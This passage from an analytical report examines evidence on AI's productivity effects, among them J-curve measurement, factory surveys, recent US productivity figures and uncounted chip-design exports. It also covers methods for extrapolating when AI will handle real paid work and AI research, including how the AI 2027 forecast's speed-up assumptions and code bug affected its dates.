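With continuous retraining, measured output takes ten years to recover, but measured growth is too low only in year 1, when uncounted investment rises from 0 to 5. After that, measured growth is slightly too high. Uncounted investment has to keep rising to hold measured growth down year after year.

### Evidence from earlier technologies

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate uncounted investment from stock prices. They treat a company's market value above its recorded assets as intangible capital (or the cost of installing new capital quickly). Each dollar of research and development was associated with two to three dollars of market value. An earlier study had found about $12 of market value per dollar of computers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed $10 for software and hardware.

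Research spending has grown steadily for decades, so the two terms of the formula nearly cancel and the error is negligible. Software investment has mostly grown faster than other investment since the 1990s, so its error is large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' revised results put true productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The 2018 draft gave 15.9% and 22% for the same dates, so the estimates are sensitive to the method.

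The 15.9% error in the level built up over decades. The revised figures imply that official statistics understated growth by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. In the draft, correcting for intangibles also failed to explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004. The correction increased the slowdown from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points a year because it added even more to growth in the earlier period.

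Relying on stock prices is a particular problem for AI. If investors overvalue AI companies, the method will count the excess value as intangible capital.

### Losses in American factories

The most direct evidence on AI comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys, conducted with the US Census Bureau, that asked tens of thousands of plants and firms about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. By 2021, before ChatGPT, about 23% of plants used some form of AI, such as machine vision for quality control or software that learns to forecast sales.

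The researchers estimated the early losses in three ways. First, they compared plants that were similar in size, equipment, management and other technology. Those one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined). Second, they compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017 and found a loss of about 2%. Third, they used the fact that plants adopted more AI when their managers reported no lack of AI expertise, and found a loss of about 44%.

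The 44% estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample. It is also valid only if AI expertise affected productivity solely through AI use. The researchers tested this assumption in several ways, but a loss that would wipe out the average plant's profits is a poor guide to the typical adopter. The two smaller estimates are more relevant to national statistics, and losses of 1% or 2% could hide only a gain of about the same size.

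Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 had grown faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. This fits the rising part of the J-curve. But the comparison leaves out firms that closed, so selection may explain some of the difference. The data also can't show when the turning point came, because the surveys did not record when each plant adopted AI and the performance figures end in 2022.

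McElheran, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the early productivity losses to the disruption of adopting AI, and not just to measurement error. Plants that adopted AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants also abandoned management practices that had helped them use front-line workers' knowledge, and this change could explain about half of their lost productivity. To the extent that these losses are real, the statistics correctly include them. A forecaster can still expect a later recovery, but shouldn't add the lost output back to today's figures.

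### Has US productivity turned up?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the productivity upturn had begun. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, as the economy moved from investment into a "harvest phase". A revision had just cut the year's job gains from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson added that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm the trend.

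Official figures for productivity growth in 2025 were lower. Trading Economics' *US Q3 Productivity Growth Confirmed at 2-Year High* (2026) gives 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024, when fewer people were using AI. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the newest quarter. But quarterly rates are noisy, and growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

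Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment or use it more intensively. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity that adjusts for both. That measure grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, as Luck notes in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

| Measure | Period | Growth |
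|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, Brynjolfsson's estimate | 2025 | 2.7% |
| Output per hour, official | 2024 | 3.0% |
| Output per hour, official | 2025 | 2.2% |
| Output per hour, official | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation | Year to first quarter of 2026 | 0.07% |

The weak total factor productivity growth in the last row is hard to reconcile with a harvest phase, in which measured productivity should grow faster than true productivity. It doesn't rule out a J-curve, because measured growth would also be weak while firms are still investing. But strong growth in output per hour can't be evidence of the harvest phase if weak total factor productivity growth is taken as evidence of the investment phase, at least not for the same firms in the same year.

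Factors other than AI could also explain the growth in output per hour. In an analysis that appears in Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026), the economist Tedeschi found that productivity is growing faster in industries with high AI adoption, but that it already was before the pandemic. He traces the recent gains to heavier use of existing factories, servers and hotel rooms. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, tighter immigration policy may also have raised average output per hour by removing workers from low-productivity industries such as farming and construction. This would raise the average even if the remaining workers produced no more per hour than before.

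Economists at the Federal Reserve mostly agree that AI's contribution to productivity growth has been small. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a few industries accounted for most of the productivity gains since late 2022 and that AI adoption explained little of the shift. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent pickup to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Abdelrahman and Foerster, 2026) finds no strong evidence of a new era yet, but notes that the signals were similarly mixed in the early 1990s, before productivity surged.

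Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, sees a small effect of AI on productivity. In a July interview in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), he estimated that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, a period in which productivity grew by 2.1% a year. In November, *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) still called the signs of an effect "debatable and not large". On this evidence, the US figures neither show an AI-driven upturn nor rule out the start of one.

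### Chip design that GDP leaves out

Apart from the J-curve effect, US statistics also miss some of the value of AI hardware produced by "fabless" chipmakers, mainly Nvidia, which design chips in the United States and pay foreign companies to manufacture them. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that this omission has led official figures to understate GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year.

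In Epoch's example, Nvidia pays a contractor in Asia $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker then sells it, inside a server, to an American data centre for $50,000. GDP is domestic spending plus exports minus imports, so the $50,000 of spending and the $50,000 of imports cancel out. The accounts should also include a $30,000 export for Nvidia's contribution, but customs records contain no export because the chip never crosses the US border on its way to the server maker. A separate payment for the design would have counted as an export of intellectual property, but there is no such payment, so GDP omits the $30,000. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, confirmed to Epoch that it lacks the data to record such sales.

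If Nvidia's profits keep growing at their current pace, the understatement could reach almost two percentage points a year by the end of 2028. The problem matters now because the gap is widening so quickly, whereas a constant gap would not affect growth rates.

Correcting the error would raise measured productivity growth by a similar amount, which is large compared with the effects economists are debating. But the missing value comes from selling chips and would be just as large if the data centres that bought them had produced nothing useful, so it is not evidence that AI has made its users more productive or can do more of their work.

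### How large the hidden investment would have to be

Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which makes it difficult for uncounted investment to mask a boom. To mask one percentage point of growth a year for five years, such investment would have to rise by at least 5% of output, and by more once the early projects began to produce returns. If it used labour and equipment in the usual proportions, the average worker would spend two hours of a 40-hour week on it by the fifth year. If firms producing a quarter of output did all of it, their staff would spend a full day a week on it. Some firms may devote that much time to it, but probably not firms that make up a quarter of the economy.

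Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated for 2017 that explaining the whole of that period's shortfall in US growth would have required $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment for each dollar of recorded AI investment. They thought this was possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller. In their revised paper, they describe the effects of AI as small but growing.

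A forecaster who relies on the J-curve today should make similarly specific claims about both size and timing. Several findings would then count against it:

- Surveys of working time show that firms with weak productivity spend little on retraining or reorganisation.
- Firms that adopted AI without reorganising have the same weak results as firms that reorganised heavily.
- Uncounted investment levels off, but measured productivity does not rise.
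- Early adopters are no more productive than similar firms by a date that the forecaster named in advance.

The last test needs a reasonably short deadline. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes about 25 years of slow growth after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine arrived, and again after computers did. A similar delay after ChatGPT's release would postpone the test until 2047. The manufacturing study suggests a shorter wait, since firms that used AI in 2017 were growing faster within four years. If firms that adopted language models in 2023 and reorganised around them still have no advantage by 2028, the J-curve will be a much weaker explanation for the lack of gains.

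### What the J-curve can't explain

The J-curve can explain weak productivity figures for a country or a company. In the July interview, Furman divided firms into three groups. Most have not adopted AI at scale. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Others have hired many people to explore it, so their hours have risen but their output has not. National figures average all three groups, so they could improve as more firms learn to use AI well, even if AI itself stopped improving.

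Slow adoption and lagging statistics can't explain why an AI agent fails a freelance project on the Remote Labor Index or writes code that maintainers would reject. No firm has to retrain anyone for these tests, and the evaluators examine the finished work instead of national accounts.

A field trial falls between these cases. In METR's 2025 trial, the only relevant investment was the time developers spent learning to use the AI. This might explain some of the slowdown, but their results did not improve over their first 50 hours with the main tool.

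### Slow diffusion and AI that does whole jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect a surge once firms have reorganised. Others think AI's effects will arrive gradually over decades because technologies spread slowly. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls and concluded that AI's slow start fits a century-old pattern, in which factory owners took a generation to redesign their buildings around electric motors. Furman forecasts that AI will raise US productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

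The historical comparison is a good reason to expect delays while AI helps people with parts of their jobs, but a weaker one for an AI that can do a whole job. Electric motors were of limited use until owners rearranged their factories. A publisher switching to an AI translator would have much less to reorganise, because it could send the AI the same books it used to send a person and get the same product back.

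Infante's *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* uses a translation example to show how sudden the change could be. A person takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences, at $60 an hour. Checking a machine translation takes 100 hours, plus the time to redo any wrong sentences, and each error that reaches readers costs the publisher $50. If redoing a sentence takes as long as translating it, the machine saves nothing until it gets a third of the sentences right. At 50% accuracy, it cuts costs by 17%. Savings then grow steadily until accuracy reaches about 97.4%, when publishing the machine's work unchecked becomes cheaper and human work per book falls from 108 hours to zero.

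Under this model, as in Hong and colleagues' threshold argument, the slow spread of today's AI is weak evidence about how fast a more reliable AI would spread, although different tasks would again cross the threshold at different times. Replacing people could also have hidden drawbacks, since McElheran and colleagues' findings on older factories suggest that firms can lose valuable knowledge along with the people who hold it.

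Reaching the necessary reliability can also take a long time. Infante points out that Waymo's cars could drive some routes without help in 2010, but the company took about a decade and a half to remove the human safety monitor. Most of that delay came from making the system reliable enough, so a forecaster should count it as time spent on capability, not diffusion.

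## Dates obtained by extrapolating real-work measures

Forecasts of when AI will be reliable enough for paid work usually give later dates when they extrapolate measures of paid work instead of benchmarks, but the difference is smaller than AI's weak results on real work might suggest. Extrapolating benchmark trends gives dates between March 2027 and February 2028 for AI to complete one-month software tasks with 50% success. Most extrapolations from real work reach their thresholds between 2027 and 2029. Much later dates come from requiring near-perfect reliability or from measuring when robots become cheaper than people.

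### Gaps in level and gaps in growth rate

Suppose AI's time horizon on real work is shorter than its benchmark horizon by a factor $g$, and both double every $D$ months. This is a gap in level, and it delays every milestone by

$$D \cdot \log_2 g \text{ months.}$$

If the real-work horizon doubles more slowly, every $D_r$ months, there is also a gap in growth rate. With a benchmark horizon of $H$ today and a milestone at $H^*$, the delay becomes

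$$D_r \log_2 g + (D_r - D)\log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H}\right).$$

The second term grows with the distance to the milestone.

Time horizons for computer use, meaning work through a screen, mouse and keyboard, are among the furthest below METR's headline figures. In February 2026, Epoch AI reported that horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those figures but grew at about the same rate of two doublings a year. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6, so AI would reach a given horizon on these tasks 2.7 to 3.3 years after METR's headline figure reaches it. The table compares this gap with two ratios from earlier sections.

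| Gap in level | Ratio | Delay if horizons double every 105 days | Every four months | Every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that maintainers accept, compared with code that passes tests | 7 | 10 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| Work inside OpenAI, by Naam's estimate | 33 | 17 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| Computer use, low estimate | 40 | 18 months | 21 months | 32 months |
| Computer use, high estimate | 100 | 23 months | 27 months | 40 months |

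Even a hundredfold gap adds only two to three years to a forecast, because exponential growth closes it quickly. Faster growth shortens the delay only if it applies to real work too. If METR's software horizon now doubles every four months while the computer-use horizon still doubles every six, the 40-fold gap delays one-month tasks by 39 months instead of 32, and one-year tasks by 46.

Whether a gap matters also depends on the milestone. An AI that replaces software engineers can do much of its work through text commands, while one that replaces office administrators probably can't.

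### Workers' ratings of AI answers

Most real-work measures have no time horizon, so a forecaster has to extrapolate success rates. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* for a much wider range of occupations than the 44 in OpenAI's GDPval. They started with 18,786 tasks from O\*NET and used GPT-4 to select the 63% on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. One example is to prepare three restaurant bills after the till has broken down, and another is to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

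The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. They recruited workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation. Each worker confirmed that an example was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated five answers on a nine-point scale. The workers did not know that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient, 8 means average quality, and 9 means superior quality.

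The preliminary results contain 17,205 ratings covering more than 3,000 tasks. The median task takes a person 2.5 hours, and 60% of answers scored at least 7. The leading models' success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

To project these rates, Mertens and colleagues fit the model

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \delta R - b\log_{10} T,$$

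where $p$ is the chance of success, $R$ is the model's release date and $T$ is the task's length. Each year of progress multiplies the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by the same factor. They project that most text-based tasks will reach 80% to 95% success by 2029 at minimally sufficient quality, with tasks of a few hours at nearly 90%. That path implies that the odds rise about 1.5-fold a year. The table continues the calculation at that rate.

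| Success rate on tasks of a few hours | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| 65% | Third quarter of 2025 (estimated from the ratings) |
| 80% | Mid-2027 |
| 90% | Mid-2029 |
| 95% | 2031 |
| 99% | 2035 |

A milestone that allows one failure in ten therefore comes about six years before one that allows one in a hundred. For a task of median length, raising the pass mark from minimally sufficient to average quality adds a little over a year at this rate, and raising it to superior quality adds between three and four years.

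Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound on the pace of progress, because growth in computing power and algorithmic improvements may slow. But the newest models they studied date from August 2025. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, so actual progress could well be faster than they projected.

The success rates are probably too high for ordinary work, because the examples exclude tasks that require opening files, using software or talking to people over several rounds. The sample also overrepresents occupations whose workers are easy to recruit, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that other occupations are harder to automate. They expect adoption to take substantially longer than the gains in ability, because firms must pay to connect AI to their own information and systems, which may not be worthwhile for small firms.

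### Sudden or gradual automation

The paper's title contrasts two ways AI could take over tasks. In a "crashing wave", AI's success rate falls steeply with task length. AI nearly always fails at tasks much longer than its horizon and nearly always succeeds at much shorter ones, so workers may see little sign of automation until shortly before it happens. In a "rising tide", the success rate depends only weakly on task length, and AI gradually improves at short and long tasks together.

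METR's results look like a wave, with AI's success on a given task rising quickly. If the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, success rises from 20% to 80% while the horizon grows 25-fold, which takes about 19 months if the horizon doubles every four months. At the rate in the workers' ratings, the same rise would take nearly seven years.

The difference comes partly from the slope. In the workers' ratings, making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate from 60% to about 52%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculate from METR's data, the same change would lower it to 34%. METR's very short tasks don't explain the gap between the slopes, because removing them barely changes METR's slope. Subject matter alone doesn't explain it either, because computing and mathematical jobs have an even flatter slope in the survey than the average job.

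Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more important cause. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right result, and a mistake at one step can ruin everything that follows, so longer tasks have more steps where this can happen. A training plan or a report can still be acceptable with a weak paragraph, so extra length reduces the chance of success less.

The survey's design may also flatten the slope. Designing the leadership programme would take a person about a week, but the AI has to produce only 700 words, and much of the person's week would go into details that don't fit in that space. Errors in the workers' time estimates also flatten the slope, because they mix long and short tasks together. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with actual times. If the workers' estimates were no better, the true slope could be nearly three times as steep as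 the measured one, which would remove most of the difference from METR's. The errors probably flatten the slope less than that, since the survey's tasks range from minutes to weeks.

The slope also determines how to read the paper's most striking number. The task length at which the leading models succeed half the time doubled every 3.8 months, about as fast as METR's horizon. This seems to show that ordinary work is keeping pace with benchmarks. But the doubling time in this model is

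$$\frac{b\,\log_{10} 2}{\delta},$$

so a flat slope (small $b$) produces fast doubling even when success rates improve slowly. With the slope from METR's data, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 13 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to judge progress by success rates for this reason, and a forecaster shouldn't use the 3.8 months as independent support for METR's trend.

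### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Many curves fit two data points, so these scores are not enough to determine which curve to extrapolate.

A straight line adds the same number of percentage points each month. A logistic curve multiplies the odds of success by the same factor each month, so it rises slowly at first, rises fastest near 50% and levels off near 100%. The calculations below illustrate how much the choice of curve changes the projected date and are not forecasts.

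| Curve | 50% of projects | 90% of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| Straight line | March 2028 | March 2030 |

Both rows fit the two scores perfectly, yet their dates for 90% differ by more than two years.

The best recent score is closer to the logistic curve than to the straight line. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports from Anthropic's published comparisons that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The straight line predicts 23% for 9 November and the logistic curve predicts 35%, both below the best score. Redrawing both curves from the launch score to the November score makes every projected date earlier.

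| Curve | 50% of projects | 90% of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | December 2026 | August 2027 |
| Straight line | February 2027 | February 2028 |

The dates at which the curves reach 90% now differ by only six months, because less of the range remains to be extrapolated. A plain exponential would have predicted 42% for November, almost exactly the actual score, but it would pass 100% in early March 2027. Hinchcliffe warns against projecting the three-month doubling time on a score that has a ceiling.

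Between the July and November results, the odds of success rose almost fourfold for both the best Anthropic model and the best OpenAI model. OpenAI's score is still only half of Anthropic's, so a forecast based on the leading model depends on a single product and is weak evidence about the models most customers use.

The launch score is the weakest part of the calculation. It represents six successful projects out of 240, and Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 5.4%. If the July score is held fixed, that uncertainty alone would put the original logistic date for 90% automation anywhere from May 2027 to September 2028.

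The change in test conditions adds to the uncertainty. If the change doubled the score, which is the upper bound estimated earlier, the launch model would have scored about 5% under the July conditions. The logistic curve would then reach 50% in May 2027 and 90% in July 2028. Test conditions can also change even when the rules stay the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than the previous version's, so a fixed dollar budget now buys more work.

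The highest achievable score is also uncertain. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fail to match the first one's work. In METR's study of code review, maintainers accepted 68% of human changes that their projects had already merged. If freelance projects have a similar ceiling, no agent will reach 90%, and a score of 50% is closer to human performance than a 100% ceiling would imply.

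### Work that does not get harder with length

Once scores on the index were well above zero, the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from it. The Center grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken and compared each model's success rates across the groups. Success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The time-horizon method requires success to fall as tasks get longer, so it fits these data poorly, and the Center continues to report the automation rate.

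The Center's examples show why the time a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether current models can do it. Transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person, but current models can't do either. The same models can finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. Success depends on which abilities a project needs, and a single missing ability can block a short project as easily as a long one.

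The result comes from models that passed no more than 16% of projects, or 38 successes across all the groups. A moderate slope could be hard to detect with so few successes, and the Center says the pattern may change as models improve. But the workers' ratings, which use a different method and show much higher success rates, also show a weak relation between success and task length. The steep relation that METR found may be specific to software and similar technical work.

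This limits the delay formula. Freelance work seems to have no horizon, so a forecaster can't get one by dividing METR's horizon by a constant. The equivalent calculation uses odds of success. If AI's odds on one measure are $r$ times those on another, and both grow by a factor of $k$ a year, the delay is $\ln r / \ln k$ years. A tenfold gap in odds means a delay of nearly six years at the 1.5-fold annual growth implied by the workers' ratings, but less than nine months at the growth rate on the Remote Labor Index, where the top score's odds have grown about 25-fold a year. The delay depends far more on the growth rate, which differs enormously between these two measures, than on the size of the gap.

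Several factors could explain why the two measures grew at different rates. The workers' ratings cover plain answers from models up to August 2025, while the index covers agents that use software, and nearly all of its rise came in 2026. The odds on the index also started near zero. As scores approach the maximum, the remaining projects may fail because of shared weaknesses that take longer to fix.

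### A researcher's forecasts for his own job

Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried a more direct method in February 2026. He chose three tasks from his and his colleagues' work that he expected to be relatively hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and forecast when AI would produce something he would actually use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
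|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article into two publishing systems | Copied the main text but invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

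Ho based each date on different evidence. For rebuilding the website, he used METR's trend, which he expected to reach tasks of about a day by the end of 2026. He guessed that the rebuild would take several days for a person who knew the underlying paper.

That trend has moved faster than he expected, and if it has continued since March, the horizon is now 70 to 95 hours. If the horizon for work that people accept is seven times shorter, as METR found for code, it is now 10 to 14 hours and would reach three to five working days between late February and August 2027, somewhat before Ho's date. The comparison is rough because METR's human timings come from people new to the task. Someone who didn't know the paper would need longer than Ho's several days.

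Publishing an article takes Ho about two hours and requires computer use. If the computer-use horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than the five-hour headline horizon he used as an example, it is three to seven and a half minutes. At two doublings a year, it would reach two hours between February and October 2028. Ho's own estimate of mid-2028 is in the middle of that range. He also worried about reliability after an agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

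Ho found no trend to extrapolate for writing, so he relied on judgement. AI writing had improved quickly, and better coding would help with the charts and data analysis. But good writing is hard to score, which makes it hard to train for, and companies have more to gain from software. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with roughly 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000. He therefore expected writing to take the longest of the three to automate, although he finds it easier than building the website.

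The later tests at Epoch AI partly check these forecasts. Hong reported again in November that the models failed to meet the employee standard, as Ho's low odds for 2026 would suggest, but this result hardly tests Ho's dates for 2027 to 2029. Basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the tests, was not one of Ho's three tasks.

Ho does not expect AI to take his job by early 2029, even if all three forecasts are right. Once AI can do a task, people spend their time on whatever AI still does badly. If AI could prepare better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the difficult part would become asking good follow-up questions. Ho thinks this process can continue for a surprisingly long time, because people often don't discover such obstacles until they reach them. He expects AI to do large parts of his current work between 2027 and 2029, and his job to last a handful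 of years beyond that.

A forecaster who lists a job's visible tasks and takes the latest automation date among them will therefore tend to predict replacement too early. The size of the error depends on how many tasks the list omits, and three examples aren't enough to estimate that number.

### A task list for AI research

A fuller list of tasks might reduce that error for AI research, the most important job in many timeline models. O\*NET is too coarse for this purpose. One of its 15 tasks for computer research scientists is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could cover almost all of their work.

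In June 2026, Epoch AI proposed a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running experiments and systems includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working and public services stable. Epoch divided a task further if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also split up tasks that depend on research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will have that judgement.

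Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

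The list has only one set of subjective ratings so far, so there is no trend to extrapolate. If Epoch or others repeated the ratings, forecasters could track the share of tasks at level 5, or ask researchers how much AI helps them with each task. They could also use the list to see which parts of the job a benchmark with rising scores covers.

Turning the ratings into a date would still require a threshold. An average rating would be unsuitable, because the step from 4 to 5 removes the human supervisor and may matter more than all the earlier steps combined. If sixty tasks took equal time and had to be done in fixed proportions, and AI did the automated ones instantly, an uplift of 20 would require level 5 on 57 of them. Any further speedup would have to come from the other three.

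The tasks may also change. Epoch AI notes that automated researchers might not need to write memos for one another, and that AI might advance research in ways that don't resemble human work. A forecast based on a list of human tasks would then be too late, because AI could skip some of them. New tasks created by automation would make the forecast too early.

### The case against extrapolating present abilities

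All these methods start from what AI can do now. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this is reasonable for tasks at which AI is already minimally competent, but misleading for tasks it can't do. He argues that most of AI's future economic value will come from the second kind of task, so extrapolation will badly underestimate AI's effects.

His evidence is the record of earlier forecasts. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to be best at problems for which a programmer could specify the rules, shortly before deep learning made such rules unnecessary for many tasks. Later, economists described AI as cheap prediction, just before it began to generate text and images. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do included neither programming nor mathematics.

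Erdil warned in 2025 that a linear extrapolation of remote-work benchmarks could put success decades away. The Remote Labor Index has since shown how such an extrapolation can fail. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 4.17% by February 2026, then reached 41.3% nine months later. A straight line through the first two scores reaches 50% in 2035. This is stronger evidence against drawing straight lines near the bottom of a scale than against extrapolation in general, since a logistic curve drawn in July came much closer.

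As an alternative, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which shows that a system with certain resources can do any task people can. He estimates that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and that learning until age 30 takes about $10^{24}$ operations. AI developers can already match both figures, and on most tasks they have as much training data as a person sees, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm.

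Evolution found an algorithm for human-level intelligence using at most $10^{45}$ operations, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. He estimates that AI development has used between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ operations so far, and assumes that the amount needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between the current total and $10^{45}$. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the 15 to 19 factors of ten that remain. That gives a chance of 16% to 20%, which Erdil rounds to 20% and then halves to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

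This avoids anchoring on present abilities, but the result depends on the unproven assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely. The method also ignores evidence about how close current systems are, so a forecaster using it would give the same odds whether the best agent completed 2.5% or 41.3% of freelance projects. It is most useful where AI still scores near zero and there is no trend to fit.

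For physical work, the forecast date can depend heavily on the measure chosen. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can already perform three quarters of physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Erdil's objection applies strongly to this extrapolation, because it assumes that robot prices will keep falling at the past rate for four decades. If they fell four times as fast, the share would reach 10% in ten years.

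## How published timeline models have used field evidence

Extrapolating freelance scores or robot prices means assuming that the trend will continue much as before. People who model when AI will automate AI research can't assume this, because AI that speeds up research also makes better AI arrive sooner. They therefore need to know how much AI speeds up research now and how fast that effect is growing, which field trials and staff surveys try to measure. Between April 2025 and August 2026, modellers used such evidence more and more, but for most of that time it changed their forecast dates less than corrections to their own equations did.

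### The speed-ups assumed in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, depends on a feedback loop in which a fictional company's research speeds up as more of it is automated. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) expresses this loop as a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks it would take without AI's help to match one week of algorithmic progress with it. The comparison assumes no large increase in computing power.

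| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 |

A superhuman coder is harder to build than an Automated Coder. It has to be as good as a company's best engineer and 30 times as fast, and the company must be able to run 30 copies per human researcher on 5% of its computing power.

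*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) covers the years before the superhuman coder milestone. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them. He expected progress to be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 by the time AI matched the best people on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. Lifland roughly agreed. For the superhuman coder, their median multipliers on the speed of algorithmic progress were 5.5 (Jurkovic) and 8.5 (Lifland), with 80% intervals of 2 to 20 and 2.5 to 40. These figures were all judgements, and no field trial had measured any of them.

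The simulation also interpolated the multiplier between its starting and final values. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the multiplier minus one to grow exponentially, so that a multiplier rising from 1.1 to 8.5 would be 1.87 halfway. Their code left out the subtraction and gave 3.06. Simulated AI therefore sped up research far too much in the years before full automation, which made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months too early. The group disclosed the bug in December 2025. In May it had already corrected how the model handled diminishing returns to research, which delayed the median by 13 months in one version of the model and eight in the other.

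### Reactions to the 2025 trial

In an example Lifland and Jurkovic give, a 50% gain in researchers' productivity speeds up algorithmic progress by 15%. At that ratio, their starting estimate of a 3% to 30% speedup implies that AI multiplies researchers' productivity by between 1.1 and 2. METR's developer trial (Becker et al., July 2025) measured a multiplier of 0.84, which means that developers were slower with AI. The trial covered open-source maintainers, not AI researchers, so it didn't refute the estimate, but it made the upper end harder to believe.

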